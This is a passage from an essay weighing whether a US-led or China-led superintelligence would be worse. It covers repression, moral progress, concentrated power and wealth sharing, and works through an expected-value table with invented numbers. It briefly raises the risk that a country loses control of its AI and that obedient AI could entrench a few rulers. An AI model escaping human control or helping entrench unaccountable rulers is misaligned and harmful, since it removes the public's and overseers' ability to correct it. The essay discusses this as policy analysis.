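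But AI would also make repression easier, and people often do more of something when it becomes easier. Beijing detained about a million Uyghurs in the late 2010s, when the Party was richer and better armed than ever. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online debate from 2025, one participant points out that Xi has also acted against video games and boy bands, which pose little threat to his rule. If leaders impose restrictions because they think these make people better citizens, feeling secure won't make them stop. And being allowed to criticise a government is much less valuable than ordinary freedom of speech if no criticism can change that government.

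Central planning might cause less poverty than it used to, because a superintelligence could perhaps collect and process the information that market prices carry, which past planners could not. It should at least be able to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Local officials made that famine worse by reporting harvests that didn't exist. An AI system that measured the crops itself would solve this problem, provided the leader wanted accurate figures.

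Concern for moral progress, however, counts against a China-led order. Over the past few centuries, many societies have started to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. If that process is unfinished, people today are probably still wrong about something important. Suppose a future state runs trillions of conscious programs and treats them as tools. Its citizens could be rich and content while it committed the worst crime in history. Critics in an open society could point this out and persuade others, but the mistake could last forever if a few leaders decided which ideas may spread. A China-led future could therefore be pleasant and still lose most of its potential value.

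The claim that moral progress has come mostly from the West is weak evidence for this step. It rests largely on impressions and overlooks the Mohists, who argued for impartial concern for everyone in China more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. Western countries also built colonial empires and factory farms. Taiwan is a more useful example because it shares much of the mainland's culture but has free elections and open debate. This suggests that Party rule, not Chinese culture, is the obstacle to new moral ideas in China.

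Aschenbrenner has a better version of the argument, which doesn't require the West to have been right about anything. He says he supports freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a system that experiments, competes and corrects its errors. But this reasoning counts against his own plan, because an America with a decisive advantage would face no competition from other states. The argument supports open institutions and limits on whoever is ahead more than it supports American supremacy.

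### Three replies in China's favour

Critics of this case point out that China's leadership has changed its outlook before. Mao tried to abolish private business, and within a few years of his death Deng Xiaoping was encouraging it. A forecast made in Deng's time would have missed much of what Xi has done. These critics therefore find it odd to assume that one leader's views in 2026 will govern the next thousand years.

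How that change came about weakens the reply. Mao died in September 1976, and a month later his colleagues arrested his closest allies with the help of the leaders' own guard unit. Deng returned to power the following year. If machines that obeyed those allies had been guarding them, the arrests would probably have failed. A superintelligence could therefore remove the means by which the Party has changed course, unless its leaders decided to leave room for change. That decision would depend on a handful of people, and no study of China as a whole can predict it.

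The second reply is that American control might also mean rule by a few. The president commands the armed forces, a few executives control the leading AI companies, and people who reach such positions usually care about power. Even in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls a superintelligence. The existing limits on such power may not hold under pressure. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company asked for assurances that the government would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

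American institutions still offer more ways to stop an abuse than Chinese ones do. Anthropic could fight the government in open court, newspapers could report the dispute, and voters can replace Congress and the president within a few years. A Chinese laboratory that objected to surveillance would have none of these options. But every American safeguard depends on officials and soldiers who obey the courts, and AI that let a Chinese ruler govern without human enforcers would let an American one do the same. The American advantage is a better chance of settling who controls AI before anyone becomes too powerful to restrain.

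These safeguards would also protect Americans much better than everyone else. The person who opened the 2025 debate, who was neither American nor Chinese, asked what life under either system would be like for a non-citizen. About 96% of people live outside the United States and would have no vote in its elections.

The third reply concerns wealth. If machines do nearly all the work, most people will depend on whoever owns the machines. Some participants in the debate expect a party with socialist commitments to share the proceeds more widely than American billionaires would. They note that American productivity has grown for decades while many workers' pay has stagnated, and that Xi has campaigned against corruption and inequality.

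Others answer that Xi opposes "welfarism", his term for generous benefits that he thinks make people lazy. In economic downturns, his government has preferred supporting strategic industries to giving households money. Sam Altman, by contrast, has long supported a universal basic income. Both men's words are weak evidence, because neither has had the wealth of a superintelligent economy to give away. The more important question is why a government would keep supporting people whose work it no longer needs. American voters could demand a share for as long as their votes counted, while Chinese citizens would depend on the Party's goodwill or its fear of unrest, and the same technology would remove that fear.

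### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether secure rulers relax their control, whether American institutions would survive superintelligence, and which government would share more. Better evidence could narrow these, but it won't settle how much freedom matters apart from its effects on welfare, or how much better the best possible future would be than a comfortable one that never improves.

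A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of disagreement interact. Call a future "open" if people can keep correcting their moral mistakes, and give it a value of 100. A "closed" future has a lower value, s. If p is the chance that a country's lead produces an open future, the expected value of that country's lead is

100p + s(1 − p)

The numbers in the table are invented. In every row, a Chinese lead has a 10 per cent chance of producing an open future.

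| Assumptions | Chance of an open future under US lead | Value of a closed future (US / China) | US lead | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness matters most | 30% | 10 / 10 | 37 | 19 |
| Comfort is nearly as good as openness | 30% | 80 / 80 | 86 | 82 |
| Comfort is nearly as good, and China shares more | 30% | 60 / 80 | 72 | 82 |
| Openness matters most, and China shares more | 30% | 10 / 20 | 37 | 28 |
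| As above, but a few people probably rule America | 10% | 10 / 20 | 19 | 28 |

Someone who believes China would share its wealth more widely would rank China ahead only if they also thought comfort was nearly as good as openness. For someone who cares mostly about moral progress, sharing matters much less than whether America stays open. With the values in the last two rows, China ranks ahead once the chance of an open future under American leadership falls below 20 per cent. Two people could rank the countries differently because their values differ, even if they agree on all the facts, or because one of them trusts American courts more, even if they share the same values.

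The calculation leaves out rights. Someone who believes that a government must never imprison people for their religion or opinions may prefer an American lead in every row, because China does this on a scale that the United States does not. They would have to change that preference only if an American government started doing the same. The calculation also assumes that each country can control its AI. Evidence that one was much more likely to lose control would outweigh most of these differences.

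A smaller gap between the two outcomes also justifies less risk to prevent the worse one. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 percentage points, and that a war between the two countries would leave a future with a value of zero. In the first row, the policy gains 0.05 × 18, or 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of war (0.9 ÷ 37). In the second row, it gains only 0.2, and the limit falls to about 0.2 percentage points. Someone could therefore prefer an American lead and still oppose an aggressive attempt to secure it.

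Participants in the 2025 debate suggest that governments usually choose whether a Chinese superintelligence follows an American one after 3 to 6 months or after 6 to 12. Governments rarely get to choose between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. Whether a few extra months are worth a higher risk of war depends on what the leading country would do with the time.
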